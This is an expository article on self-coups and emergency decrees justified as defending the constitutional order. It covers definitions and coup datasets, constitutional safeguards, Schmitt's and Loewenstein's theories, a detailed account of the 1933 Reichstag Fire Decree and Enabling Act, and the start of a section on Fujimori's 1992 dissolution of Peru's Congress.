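# Self-coups and emergency decrees justified as defending the constitutional order

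## What a self-coup is and how emergency powers are meant to work

A self-coup, or *autogolpe* in Spanish, is a rapid, illegal seizure of power by a sitting national leader, usually a president or prime minister. The leader weakens or removes the institutions that limit the office, such as parliament, the courts or elections. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the elected president of France, dissolved the National Assembly in December 1851 and became emperor a year later. The Spanish word became common among political scientists after 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and ruled by decree.

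Leaders who carry out a self-coup attack the constitutional order, meaning the rules that settle who may govern, how one government replaces another and which bodies can check the government. They usually claim to be defending that order against terrorists, foreign agents, a corrupt legislature or a stolen election.

Most constitutions give the executive extra powers in a crisis, so a leader's claim to be defending the constitutional order needs a serious answer. A state of emergency is a declared legal condition in which the executive gains these powers and may limit some rights. Martial law is the form that gives powers to the military. An emergency decree is an order with the force of law that the executive issues under emergency powers. The German government used one in February 1933 to suspend civil liberties. A self-coup can look much like a lawful emergency on the day the decree is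 signed.

### Ordinary coups, slow takeovers and lawful emergencies

An ordinary coup removes the leader. Powell and Thyne (2011), who built one of the standard lists of coups, exclude events in which the chief executive stays in office. According to Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, a self-coup is just as organised, illegal and coercive as a military coup, but the chief executive starts it and targets another branch of government. Soldiers matter as accomplices because a president who acts outside the constitution can no longer rely on anyone's legal duty to obey and needs people who can compel obedience.

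This distinction between the two terms is fairly recent. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, trace the first serious definition of a coup to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 described bold acts that princes undertake in desperate situations, against the common law, for the general good. Leaders who carry out self-coups now usually justify them in the same way. People applied the word to Louis XIII's campaign of 1628 against the Protestants of La Rochelle. Marsteintredet and Malamud (2019), in *Coup with Adjectives*, link the change of meaning to the end of absolute monarchy. Once sovereignty passed from the prince to the people, the ruler was no longer identified with the state, and a ruler's illegal act was harder to present as an act on the state's behalf.

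A self-coup is sudden and illegal, unlike what Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on the office one at a time through votes, referendums and laws. Bermeo's main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A referendum in 2010 approved some two dozen constitutional changes, and more than three thousand sitting judges lost their posts within six months of a 2014 law on the judiciary. Each step had some kind of democratic mandate. The result may be as bad for democracy as a self-coup, or worse, but there is no single moment when the leader breaks the law.

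"Incumbent takeover" is a broader term than "self-coup" and covers any sudden or gradual expansion of a sitting leader's power at the expense of other institutions. In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) apply it to both democracies and dictatorships, and include leaders who evade term limits as well as those who close parliament.

The legal test is hard to apply in borderline cases, because a leader who controls the courts can get almost anything certified as lawful. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024 about the coup dataset they maintain, leave out the 2017 extension of President Evo Morales's eligibility in Bolivia because the courts approved it. Zhu (2024), in *Autocoups Redefined*, instead counts every extension of a leader's original term, however legal it looks, on the ground that a rule change is suspect whenever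 the person in office benefits. That closes one loophole but creates serious problems. On Zhu's definition, a president who shuts parliament, rules alone and then leaves on schedule has not carried out an autocoup, while one who wins an election with more than 90 percent of the vote has. For a study of emergency decrees, the older test of legality works better, as long as approval by a court the leader controls is treated as weak evidence of legality.

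Of the practices that resemble a self-coup, a lawful state of emergency is the hardest to distinguish from one. Pion-Berlin and colleagues quote the definition used by the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry of coups at the University of Illinois. It covers leaders who render other parts of government powerless or who illegally assume powers beyond the extraordinary measures that the constitution provides. Declaring a state of emergency is one of those measures, so a declaration alone is not a self-coup. But leaders often declare an emergency and carry out a self-coup in the same document. In Indonesia, Gambia and Ecuador, as Pion-Berlin and colleagues recount, presidents declared emergencies to justify closing legislatures or courts.

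The most useful way to assess an emergency measure is by its effect on the reviewing body, the parliament, court or other institution that can end or annul the measure against the issuer's will. Unlike a curfew, an order that sends that body's members home does not leave it intact.

### Why the counts differ

Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets with new research and verified 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, about two a year worldwide. Goldsmith also lists 90 candidates that did not fully meet the criteria, a large number of borderline cases for a list of that length. In January 2021, David Nakamura of *The Washington Post* reported an estimate of 148 attempts since 1946, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. The similar totals are only weak evidence that the counts agree, because they cover different periods and Goldsmith found that researchers disagree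 even about where and when self-coups have happened.

Baturo and Tolstrup count 495 incumbent takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries from 1918 to 2019. They do not require a takeover to be sudden or illegal, so they include Hungary under Viktor Orbán as well as presidents who send tanks to parliament. By contrast, Pion-Berlin and colleagues found only 31 self-coups among 943 coups of all kinds in an earlier version of the Cline Center's data, and only nine of the 31 began in countries that were at least minimally democratic. The Cline Center now lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, but 281 of them never got past conspiracy.

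These choices affect the success rate as well as the totals. Chin and Wright record 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945 and report that more than four in five succeeded. In the smaller set of Pion-Berlin and colleagues, two of seven attempts in presidential democracies succeeded, as did both attempts in parliamentary ones. Part of the gap is noise from small samples. Part is probably due to Chin and Wright including many attacks on opposition parties and elections, which are easier to carry out than closing a working congress. The four-in-five figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often presidents succeed in dissolving parliament.

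The trend also depends on the definition. Bermeo counts an executive coup only when a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright, and found five in the 1990s and one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Chin and Wright find that a third of all attempts by elected leaders since 1946 took place in the ten years before December 2024. These findings can both be right, because Bermeo's count ends before that decade begins and only about one in five of the leaders in Chin and Wright's data suspends or annuls the constitution.

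By their count, only a quarter of self-coup attempts in democracies involve an emergency declaration, or roughly a dozen cases in eight decades. Any general statement about self-coups by emergency decree in democracies therefore rests on few cases, and each is worth examining individually.

### The usual safeguards

The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator in an emergency. One of the two consuls named him, normally on the Senate's advice, to deal with a particular danger, and he had to step down within six months. Modern constitutions split these precautions into separate rules and add some that Rome lacked.

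Section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution allows a state of emergency only when war, invasion, general insurrection, disorder, natural disaster or another public emergency threatens the life of the nation, and the declaration is necessary to restore peace and order. A list of triggers like this gives legislators and judges something to compare with the facts. Words such as "disorder" can be interpreted broadly, and no drafter has found a way to prevent that, but no honest reading of the list would include a president's quarrel with a hostile parliament.

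One safeguard is to have one body declare the emergency and another receive the extra powers, because whoever receives them has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Under Germany's Basic Law, the government must ask for a "state of defence", and parliament decides, by two thirds of the votes cast in the lower house and with the consent of the upper house. This slows the response, so many constitutions compromise by letting the executive declare an emergency first and requiring it to seek the legislature's approval within days.

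A time limit puts the burden on those who want to continue an emergency, because the emergency ends if nobody acts. A South African declaration lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60 percent of the members. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a required majority that rises more steeply, eventually to 80 percent. Without a time limit, a president can keep emergency powers after the crisis has passed. President Charles de Gaulle of France took such powers under Article 16 in April 1961, when four generals seized Algiers, and kept them until the end of September, although the revolt had collapsed within days.

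**The legislature keeps sitting.** Under Article 16, the French parliament meets as of right while the emergency powers are in force, and the president may not dissolve the National Assembly. This rule matters more than the others because several of them depend on it. A parliament that cannot meet cannot refuse an extension, question a minister or repeal a decree.

**Court review.** In South Africa, any competent court may rule on whether an emergency declaration is valid and on what officials do under it. Courts have a poor record during crises. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Judges are slow, hesitate to second-guess generals, and depend on others to enforce their rulings. Still, a ruling can matter. When President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador entered the legislature with armed soldiers in 2020 to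 force through a loan, the Supreme Court found within days that he had violated the constitution, and, as Pion-Berlin and colleagues report, he withdrew his threat. But in May 2021, a new legislature controlled by Bukele's party removed the judges of the court's constitutional chamber.

Brazil's constitution forbids amendments during a state of defence or a state of siege, and Spain's forbids anyone to start a constitutional reform in wartime or under an emergency regime. This is partly for fairness, since opponents cannot campaign properly against an amendment while the government can ban their meetings. Emergency powers also get their authority from the constitution they are meant to protect, so a leader who uses them to write a different one is no longer using them for their purpose.

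**Rights that no government may suspend.** Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, lets a state set aside some of its obligations when a public emergency "threatens the life of the nation" and the state has officially proclaimed it. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, must respect the state's other duties under international law and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The state must also tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has set aside and why, and when the suspension ends. Certain rights stay in force throughout:

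- the right to life
- freedom from torture and cruel treatment
- freedom from slavery and servitude
- freedom from imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract
- freedom from punishment under retroactive criminal law
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

Article 4's list of rights that can't be suspended leaves out freedom of speech, assembly and association, and the right to vote. A leader could respect every right on the list and still silence the press, ban demonstrations and postpone an election. *General Comment No. 29*, issued in 2001 by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, narrowed this gap by stating that a return to normality must be the predominant objective of any suspension of rights. Article 4 is still far better at protecting individuals from the worst abuses than at preventing the closure of parliaments.

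### Schmitt's two dictatorships

All these rules rest on the assumption that the law can govern its own suspension. The German jurist Carl Schmitt doubted this, and in *Dictatorship* (1921) he drew a distinction that later defenders of emergency rule have relied on, knowingly or not. A commissarial dictator is commissioned by an existing authority, sets parts of the constitution aside to remove a specific danger, and then hands the power back. A sovereign dictator sees the existing constitution as the obstacle and claims to act for the people in making a new one. Schmitt modelled the first on the Roman dictatorship and the second on the National Convention, the assembly that ruled revolutionary France.

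The best argument for allowing commissarial dictatorship is that people can apply legal rules only under certain conditions. Nobody can hold an election in a city under bombardment, and nobody who drafts a constitution can foresee every danger or every remedy. If a constitution forbade all departures from its text, obeying it might therefore lead to its destruction. Abraham Lincoln made much the same case in July 1861, after he had suspended habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) without waiting for Congress. He asked whether all the laws but one should fail in order to keep that one from being broken. His example is persuasive because Congress continued to meet and passed a law on the suspension in 1863, and because he stood for re-election during the war, in 1864, when he expected to lose.

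The distinction between a commissarial and a sovereign dictator depends on what the dictator intends and later does, and nobody can observe either on the first day. Every sovereign dictator has reason to pose as a commissarial one. The Roman system dealt with this by having one authority judge that an emergency existed and another person respond to it. Schmitt abandoned this separation almost at once. In *Political Theology* (1922), the sovereign decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. The political theorist John McCormick has criticised this shift for removing what made the Roman office safe. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933. A leader who carries out a self-coup makes both decisions, like the sovereign Schmitt described in 1922, and grants himself the emergency powers.

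Soldiers who overthrow governments also make the commissarial promise to restore the constitution. Bermeo uses the term "promissory coups" for cases in which the plotters present the ouster as a defence of democratic legality and promise early elections. Such coups made up 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 and 85 percent afterwards. Of the twelve that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012, few led quickly to competitive elections, and Bermeo could find no case in which democracy deepened after the plotters or their allies won the vote. An incumbent with an electoral mandate may have better reasons than a general to keep such a promise. But a stated intention to restore the constitution is weak evidence on its own, much weaker than a fixed end date that someone else controls.

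### Militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had fled to the United States, supplied the other idea in a two-part 1937 article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights*. Militant democracy is the view that a democracy may restrict groups that would use its freedoms to abolish it. Loewenstein saw fascism less as a doctrine than as a technique for taking power. Its movements used free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to destroy the system that granted them, while democrats stood by out of respect for legal equality. He surveyed the laws that European states had already passed against such movements, including bans on party militias and political uniforms. He also accepted the temporary suspension of rights and the use of emergency legislation where obstruction had blocked the normal work of parliament.

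The argument is strongest on reversibility. Courts and voters can later correct a wrongful ban on a party, but they lose the means to correct any mistake if the democracy wrongly tolerates a party that goes on to abolish elections. The history of the 1930s makes this hard to dismiss.

A government that is allowed to restrict the enemies of democracy has a strong incentive to label its rivals as enemies, and Loewenstein offered no reliable way to prevent this. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had raised a more basic objection in 1932, arguing that a democracy that maintains itself by force against the will of the majority has already stopped being a democracy.

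After the war, West Germany took the decision to ban a party away from the government. Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, and it has banned two, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 the court found the aims of the far-right National Democratic Party unconstitutional but refused to ban it because it had no real prospect of achieving them. A president who closes a legislature in the name of militant democracy skips that procedure. Loewenstein had in mind movements trying to gain power, whereas the leader of a self-coup already commands the police and the army, and the supposed enemies are often elected members of parliament.

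## Germany 1933: the Reichstag Fire Decree

Fire gutted the chamber of the Reichstag, the German parliament, on the evening of 27 February 1933, four weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor. The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended most civil liberties until the Nazi regime fell in 1945. The decree rested on an article of the constitution that presidents had already used more than a hundred times, and officials copied much of its wording from the decrees of democratic governments.

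### Article 48

The Weimar constitution, which gave Germany its first democracy in 1919, was written in expectation of unrest and gave the president broad powers to deal with it. Under Article 48, a president who saw a serious threat to public safety and order could take "the measures necessary" to restore them, call in the army and temporarily suspend seven basic rights. The cabinet had to countersign these measures, and the Reichstag could force the president to repeal them.

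But the president also appointed the cabinet and could dissolve the Reichstag. Dyzenhaus (1997), in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, follows the former official Arnold Brecht in blaming this combination more than the breadth of Article 48. A president could choose ministers who would countersign his decrees and then dissolve a Reichstag that might object. In July 1930, when the Reichstag voted to repeal Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's financial decrees, Hindenburg dissolved it and soon issued a new version of them.

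Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the republic's first president, used the article 63 times in 1923 and 1924 alone, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*. Hindenburg used it 60 times in 1932. The museum contrasts Ebert, who gave his powers back after short periods, with Hindenburg, who routinely governed by decree.

Ebert left a dangerous precedent. In *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*, the historians Thomas Raithel and Irene Strenge (2000) trace the standard form of a Weimar state of emergency to a model decree that the Justice Ministry drafted in the summer of 1919. Ebert's governments used its parts in varying combinations in more than a dozen regional emergencies up to 1921 and a nationwide one from September 1923 to February 1924. Parliament never passed the statute meant to regulate states of emergency, partly because Hindenburg resisted any limit on his powers.

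### The takeover of Prussia

On 20 July 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia, the largest German state, with almost two thirds of the population. That government, a coalition led by the Social Democrats, was the Nazis' most important institutional obstacle. It had lost its majority in the April election but stayed on as a caretaker because nobody else could form a government. Anticipating this, the coalition had changed the rules before the election so that a new prime minister needed an absolute majority.

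Papen's government had helped to create the disorder that it then used to justify taking control of Prussia. In June it lifted the ban on the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, while keeping the ban on the Communist equivalent, and it forbade state governments to ban the SA. Street fighting killed 99 people and wounded more than a thousand. Hindenburg signed the decree against Prussia on 14 July, and Dyzenhaus recounts that Papen held it back until the violence gave him an excuse to use it. On 17 July a street battle in Altona, near Hamburg, left 17 dead. Three days later Papen made himself commissioner for Prussia, on the pretext that its Social Democrats meant to conspire with the Communists against the Nazis. A separate decree placed Berlin and the surrounding province under martial law for just under a week, in case anyone resisted.

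The Prussian ministers considered armed resistance but expected to lose, so they went to the Staatsgerichtshof, the court that settled disputes between the national government and the states. On 25 October the court rejected the allegation that Prussia had neglected its duties but upheld most of the takeover. The judges reasoned that Germany had been on the verge of civil war, that the president could decide how much of the Prussian state to take over, and that it made no difference whether the national government had helped cause the disorder. They left the Prussian ministers a few rights, such as representing Prussia in the upper house.

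Carl Schmitt, who argued for the national government, had wanted the court to go further and leave the whole question to the president, whom he regarded as the guardian of the constitution in political matters. Hermann Heller, who represented Prussia's Social Democrats, objected that this would leave nothing of the constitution except Article 48. Hans Kelsen, who took no part in the case, complained that the judges had no principled reason for enforcing some limits and not others.

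Dyzenhaus doubts that a ruling for Prussia would have had much direct effect, since Papen had already had three months to dismantle its institutions. Such a ruling might still have damaged the appearance of legality that Papen, and later Hitler, wanted to keep. The most important result for the events of February 1933 was that the national government now controlled the Prussian police.

### From Hitler's appointment to the decree

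Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January 1933 and dissolved the Reichstag two days later, with a new election set for 5 March. Hitler's cabinet included only two other Nazis. On 4 February the government obtained an emergency decree that let it restrict newspapers and public meetings. Most of the decree came from a draft that Papen's government had prepared during a Berlin transport strike in November 1932 but never used. A decree of 6 February took away the powers that the court had left to the Prussian ministers. On 22 February Hermann Göring, who ran the Prussian Interior Ministry as commissioner, turned the SA into auxiliary police.

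The fire broke out shortly after nine in the evening on 27 February. By about eleven the Nazi leaders had met at the Reichstag, and the order went out to arrest every Communist member of parliament and party official and to ban every Communist newspaper. The police at first relied on the decree of 4 February. Later that night Ludwig Grauert, head of the police section in Göring's ministry, suggested a new decree against arson and terrorism, according to his own later account. Raithel and Strenge think he wanted a legal basis for arrests that his superiors had already ordered.

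Interior Minister Wilhelm Frick brought a draft to the cabinet late the next morning. He said he had first meant to extend the decree of 4 February but had then modelled the draft on the July 1932 decree for Berlin. Papen, now vice-chancellor, objected only to the clause on state governments. He proposed that the president decide when to apply it, and warned that Bavaria might otherwise proclaim its crown prince king. That afternoon he settled for wording that gave the power to "the Reich government" instead of the interior minister. Justice Minister Franz Gürtner asked for the decree to cover more offences. Hindenburg signed early that evening and assured the worried premier of Bavaria by telegram that he intended no nationwide state of emergency, only a special decree against Communist agitation.

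Historians still argue about who set the fire. Police found Marinus van der Lubbe, a 24-year-old Dutchman, in the building with firelighters. In *The Conspiracists* (London Review of Books), Richard J. Evans rejects the theory of a Nazi plot and argues that Hitler sincerely suspected a Communist one. In 2019 a newspaper group published a 1955 affidavit by Hans-Martin Lennings, a former SA man, who said he had driven van der Lubbe to the Reichstag (DW, *New report casts doubt on Reichstag fire*, 2019).

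Knowing whether Marinus van der Lubbe acted alone or the Nazis were involved would settle how much blame the Nazi leaders deserve for the fire. It would not change the decree's wording, its legal basis or how the police used it, and neither theory involves the Communist uprising that the government claimed to be preventing. Frick's officials had older decrees to copy from, which explains the speed of the drafting more simply than some writers' view that the Nazis planned everything in advance.

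### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The decree's full title is "Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People and State". Its opening sentence cites Article 48 and gives the purpose as "a defensive measure against Communist acts of violence that endanger the state", in the translation that German History in Documents and Images published as *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*.

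Paragraph 1 suspends seven articles of the constitution "until further notice". They are all the articles that Article 48 allowed a president to suspend:

- personal liberty (Article 114)
- the inviolability of the home (115)
- the privacy of post, telegraph and telephone (117)
- freedom of opinion and of the press (118)
- freedom of assembly (123)
- freedom of association (124)
- the protection of property (153)

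The police could now hold people in "protective custody" without charge. Publishers, who could still appeal against a ban under the decree of 4 February, lost that right.

Under paragraph 2 of the decree, if a state does not take the measures needed to restore public safety and order, the national government "may temporarily take over" the powers of that state's highest authority. The national government thus decides for itself whether a state has failed, and takes over its powers if it decides so. Paragraph 3 requires state and local officials to obey the national government.

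Paragraph 4 punishes anyone who disobeys an order issued to carry out the decree, or incites others to. The minimum penalty is a month in prison or a fine of 150 marks. If the disobedience causes a death, the penalty is death unless there are mitigating circumstances. The press paid little attention to Paragraph 4, but it was one of the most useful to the regime because it let officials in effect create new crimes by issuing orders.

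Paragraph 5 imposes the death penalty for several crimes that previously carried life imprisonment, including high treason, arson and damage to railways. It also permits a death sentence for plotting to kill the president or a minister, for armed rioting and for taking political hostages. Paragraph 6 puts the decree into force the same day, with no end date.

### What was old and what was new

For decades many historians followed Brecht, who had helped to draft several of Ebert's decrees and wrote about them in exile in 1944. He saw a "terrible gap" in the February 1933 decree because it left out a law of 4 December 1916. According to Brecht, Ebert's decrees had always applied that law, and the Nazis were the first to omit it. The law gave people in protective custody a hearing before a judge by the day after their arrest, access to a lawyer and a body to which they could complain.

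Raithel and Strenge show that he was wrong. Ebert's nationwide decree of September 1923 also left out the safeguards, and the government added them only three months later, after many complaints and a motion from the Social Democrats. The Berlin decree of July 1932 had none. Another historian, Ulrich Kolbe, had pointed this out in 1965, with almost no effect on the textbooks.

The decree's phrase "until further notice" also appears in most of the earlier decrees and in the 1919 model, although some historians have contrasted it with the constitution's "temporarily". All of paragraph 1 repeats the standard Weimar clause. Most of the decree's penalties come from the 1919 model and the 1923 decree.

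| | April 1920 | September 1923 | July 1932 | February 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Much of northern and central Germany | Whole country | Berlin and Brandenburg | Whole country |
| Who received executive power | Civilian commissioners | Defence minister | Defence minister | No special office; the government could displace any state |
| Rights suspended | "Temporarily" | "Until further notice" | "Until further notice" | "Until further notice" |
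| Safeguards for detainees | Yes | Added after three months | No | No |
| Special courts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stated aim | Restoring public safety and order | The same | The same | Defence against Communist violence |

Earlier Weimar states of emergency had aimed to restore public safety and order, a goal that a government can reach. The heading of the Reichstag Fire Decree instead gave its purpose as "protection of the people and state", which has no natural end. Its opening sentence also named one political movement as the enemy, which no earlier Weimar state of emergency had done.

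The decree's main novelty was paragraph 2. Germany had known nationwide martial law and regional civil emergencies, but never a civil emergency covering the whole country. Earlier civil decrees had given power to commissioners with fixed districts. The new decree let the cabinet displace any state government, without limit and without the presidential order that the first part of Article 48 required. Raithel and Strenge judge that this went far beyond what Weimar emergency law had allowed, and Papen and the Bavarians objected to this clause for that reason.

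Control of the police made the power effective. In January 1924 the army chief, Hans von Seeckt, had called a civil emergency a "blunt weapon", which was true then because the police answered to the states. By February 1933 the national government controlled the Prussian police, the Nazis dominated six smaller state governments, and the SA was available as auxiliary police. The army stayed out. On 1 March Defence Minister Werner von Blomberg told his commanders that SA squads were marching and killing people, and that the army should observe "benevolent neutrality".

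Hindenburg's choice between a civil and a military emergency may have been the last real opportunity to stop Hitler. Ernst Fraenkel, a Berlin lawyer who fled Germany in 1938, considered it the decisive act of Hindenburg's career. Martial law would have given the emergency powers to conservative generals, and Fraenkel points out in *The Dual State* (1941) that the SA was still a negligible fighting force compared with the army and the police. The generals were not democrats, so martial law would hardly have saved the republic, but it would have kept the powers from the Nazis, the one party that already had a private army.

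### Why newspapers were reassured

Editors who still had some freedom compared the decree with the emergency of 1923, which the republic had survived. They noticed that this time the government had not called in the army, set up special courts or mentioned commissioners for the states, though Frick had been threatening for weeks to appoint them. The liberal *Frankfurter Zeitung* took the absence of special courts as a sign that independent judges would keep the police in check, and it read paragraph 2 as essentially a warning to the states. Officials encouraged this reading. They told the press that the paragraph had nothing to do with commissioners, and Frick assured Bavaria's representative in Berlin that the decree was meant to make them unnecessary.

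Some papers took comfort in the decree's stated purpose. The *Vossische Zeitung*, another liberal daily, argued on 3 March that the decree did not cover measures with other political aims. This was a sensible reading of the text and may also have been a discreet warning.

On 3 March 1933 the Prussian Interior Ministry extended the measures in the Reichstag Fire Decree to everyone who worked with Communists and supported their aims, "even if only indirectly". This wording could cover almost any independent activity. In 1935 Berlin's highest regional court applied the decree to members of a church youth group, reasoning that stressing religious differences divided Germans and so served Communism. Raithel and Strenge recount that the authorities used the decree even against opponents of vaccination. An earlier reassurance about special courts held for three weeks, until the government created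 them on 21 March 1933 under a Brüning decree of 1931 that was still in force.

### The election and the Enabling Act

The police arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats in the last days of the campaign and banned their meetings and newspapers. The Nazis still won only 43.9 percent of the vote on 5 March and needed their conservative coalition partner, the German National People's Party, for a majority. The decree's effect on the result is hard to judge. Intimidation kept opponents from campaigning, but the brutality may also have put some voters off.

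Over the following days the Nazis took over the remaining states. SA men made trouble in the streets, and the national government cited this as grounds to intervene under paragraph 2. State governments resigned or lost office, and commissioners took charge until Nazi governments replaced them. The Nazis took over Bavaria on 9 March, nine days after Frick's assurance.

The decree let the government arrest its opponents and displace state governments, but it did not let the cabinet pass laws. It also depended on the president's authority, and in theory the new Reichstag could still demand its repeal. The Enabling Act removed both constraints. *The Enabling Act*, as published by German History in Documents and Images, let the cabinet enact laws by itself, including laws that deviated from the constitution, as long as they did not affect the Reichstag and the upper house as institutions. The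 chancellor would prepare these laws, and the president no longer had to sign them.

The Enabling Act needed a two-thirds majority. The government illegally excluded the Communist members and was still 31 votes short, according to *Enabling Act Adopted* (German History in Documents and Images). Hitler won over the Catholic Centre Party with a promise to respect the Church. He also told the Reichstag, falsely, that he would use the new powers only in emergencies. On 23 March, with the SA and SS surrounding the building, members voted 444 to 94 in favour, according to *The Enabling Act* (Anne Frank House). Only the Social Democrats voted against. The act took effect the next day.

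The Centre Party's votes decided the passage of the Enabling Act, and no one can say how its members would have voted without armed men outside. Excluding the Communists did not change the result, because the 444 votes in favour would have met the two-thirds requirement in the 647-seat Reichstag even if every Communist had attended and voted against.

The Enabling Act contained the usual safeguards. It was to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced Hitler's, and it left the president's powers "unaffected". In 1937 a Reichstag made up only of Nazis and their invited guests extended the act. Hitler had already taken over the presidency when Hindenburg died in 1934.

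### Does "self-coup" fit?

Fraenkel opens *The Dual State* by calling the decree of 28 February the "constitutional charter" of the Third Reich. He argued that Germany under Hitler had two systems of government. Courts and statutes still regulated contracts, property and most business life, but under the decree, officials acted without legal limits in any matter they chose to treat as political. Raithel and Strenge find Fraenkel's phrase slightly misleading because it understates the importance of the Enabling Act. It still describes police practice well, since the Gestapo, the secret police, relied on the decree for years.

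Hitler already headed the government, and the Enabling Act came less than eight weeks after his appointment, so the events were sudden enough to count as a self-coup. It is harder to show that the decree was illegal. The president signed it, the cabinet countersigned it, paragraph 1 stayed within Article 48, and German courts had long refused to review whether emergency measures were necessary. Paragraph 2 is open to challenge because it passed a presidential power to the cabinet, but that would be a weak basis for calling the whole decree a coup.

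Hindenburg had already lawfully dissolved the Reichstag, the body that could review the decree, as he had before the Berlin decree of July 1932, and voters were about to elect a new one. The decree itself did not close the Reichstag. The attack on parliament came through the arrest of its members and the armed men around the building, neither of which appears in the decree's text.

Fraenkel's answer is the most convincing. He located the coup in how the Nazis carried out the decree, not in the fire or the decree itself. They made a temporary power permanent, turning what Schmitt would have called a commissarial dictatorship into a sovereign one. They applied an anti-Communist measure to people who were not Communists and kept elected members out of parliament. On 29 March they used the Enabling Act to extend the death penalty for arson to crimes committed before 28 February, so that a court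 could sentence van der Lubbe to death. Hindenburg had refused to sign a decree for that purpose, but the Enabling Act let the government act without his signature. "Self-coup" therefore describes the eight weeks much better than it describes the decree of 28 February, which a careful lawyer could have defended the day it was issued.

Fraenkel thought the Nazis would probably have won even if the courts had been willing to review the emergency. But he argued that the legal forms still helped them, because in those first weeks they could not yet fully depend on the army and the civil service.

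## Peru 1992, and the attempts in Guatemala in 1993 and Peru in 2022

On the night of 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress. Unlike the Reichstag Fire Decree, which rested on an emergency article, Fujimori's decree invoked no such power and suspended every part of the constitution that conflicted with it. Most Peruvians approved, and he stayed in office until 2000. Jorge Serrano of Guatemala and Pedro Castillo of Peru later made much the same announcement as president, but Serrano lost power within about a week in 1993 and Castillo in about two hours in 2022.

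### Fujimori's quarrel with Congress

Fujimori, an agricultural engineer who had never held public office, won the presidency in 1990 against the established parties. Peru was already in a real emergency. The economy was in ruins, as Human Rights Watch recounts in *Peru*, and the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency that had begun its war in 1980, was gaining ground. The army already ran much of the countryside. Cameron and Jaramillo (2022), in *Challenges to Democracy in the Andes*, describe a widespread fear that the guerrillas had fought the state to a stalemate and were about to strangle Lima. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later estimated that the conflict killed about 69,000 people between 1980 and 2000, and attributed just over half of the deaths to the Shining Path.

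Fujimori's party held only 32 of the 180 seats in the Chamber of Deputies and 14 of the 62 in the Senate, according to El Venezolano News, in *Autogolpe fallido de Castillo recuerda al fujimorazo de hace 30 años*. He needed the support of other parties, and at first they cooperated. Congress let his austerity programme go ahead, and annual inflation fell from more than 7,000 percent in 1990 to 139 percent in 1991. In June 1991 Congress also authorized him to legislate by decree on the insurgency, employment and private investment for 150 days. His government issued 126 decrees under this power, most of them in November, near the end of the period.

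Several of these decrees gave the armed forces and the intelligence service broad new powers over civilians, and Congress objected. Early in 1992 it repealed ten of the decrees and single articles of four others (*Ley 25399*, reproduced by the legal publisher LP Derecho, 2024). Another law tightened parliamentary control over the president's decrees and declarations of emergency.

Congress was also investigating the security forces. It had uncovered an illegal wiretapping network, after which a general left the intelligence service, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Peru* (1993). A Senate committee was looking into the November 1991 massacre in Barrios Altos, a poor district of Lima, where masked soldiers had killed 15 people at a party. The committee never finished its work, because Fujimori closed the Senate.

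### The address, the troops and Decree Law 25418

In his address, Fujimori blamed an ineffective parliament, corrupt judges and party leaders who, he claimed, were blocking the solution to a bankruptcy they had caused. He also cited terrorism and drug trafficking. He said he would "temporarily" dissolve Congress until voters approved a new kind of legislature in a plebiscite, and would reorganise the judiciary, the constitutional tribunal, the public prosecutor's office and the comptroller's office.

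The stated reasons only partly explain the list of targets. Few Peruvians would have denied that the courts were corrupt, and judges did release terrorism suspects, sometimes out of fear. But the comptroller audits public spending and had no part in the war. The institutions on the list were the ones that could annul the president's measures, investigate him or put him on trial.

Soldiers and tanks occupied Congress and the Palace of Justice that night. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, in *The Situation Since April 5, 1992*, reports that the presidents of both chambers were under house arrest, that security forces detained other politicians and a journalist without disclosing where they were, and that military personnel went to newspapers and broadcasters. The armed forces had agreed to this beforehand. Fujimori had put General Nicolás Hermoza in command of the army in December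 1991. Fujimori's intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, handled much of the planning.

On 6 April, with soldiers already in place, the government issued Decree Law 25418, which set up a "Government of Emergency and National Reconstruction". In Peru, a "decree law" is the traditional form of legislation for a regime without a parliament. Article 2 lists the new government's aims, Article 4 dissolves Congress and Article 5 transfers the power to make laws to the executive. Article 6 keeps Peru's treaties in force, a reassurance to foreign governments and creditors. The last article suspends any article of the constitution or any other law that conflicts with the decree.

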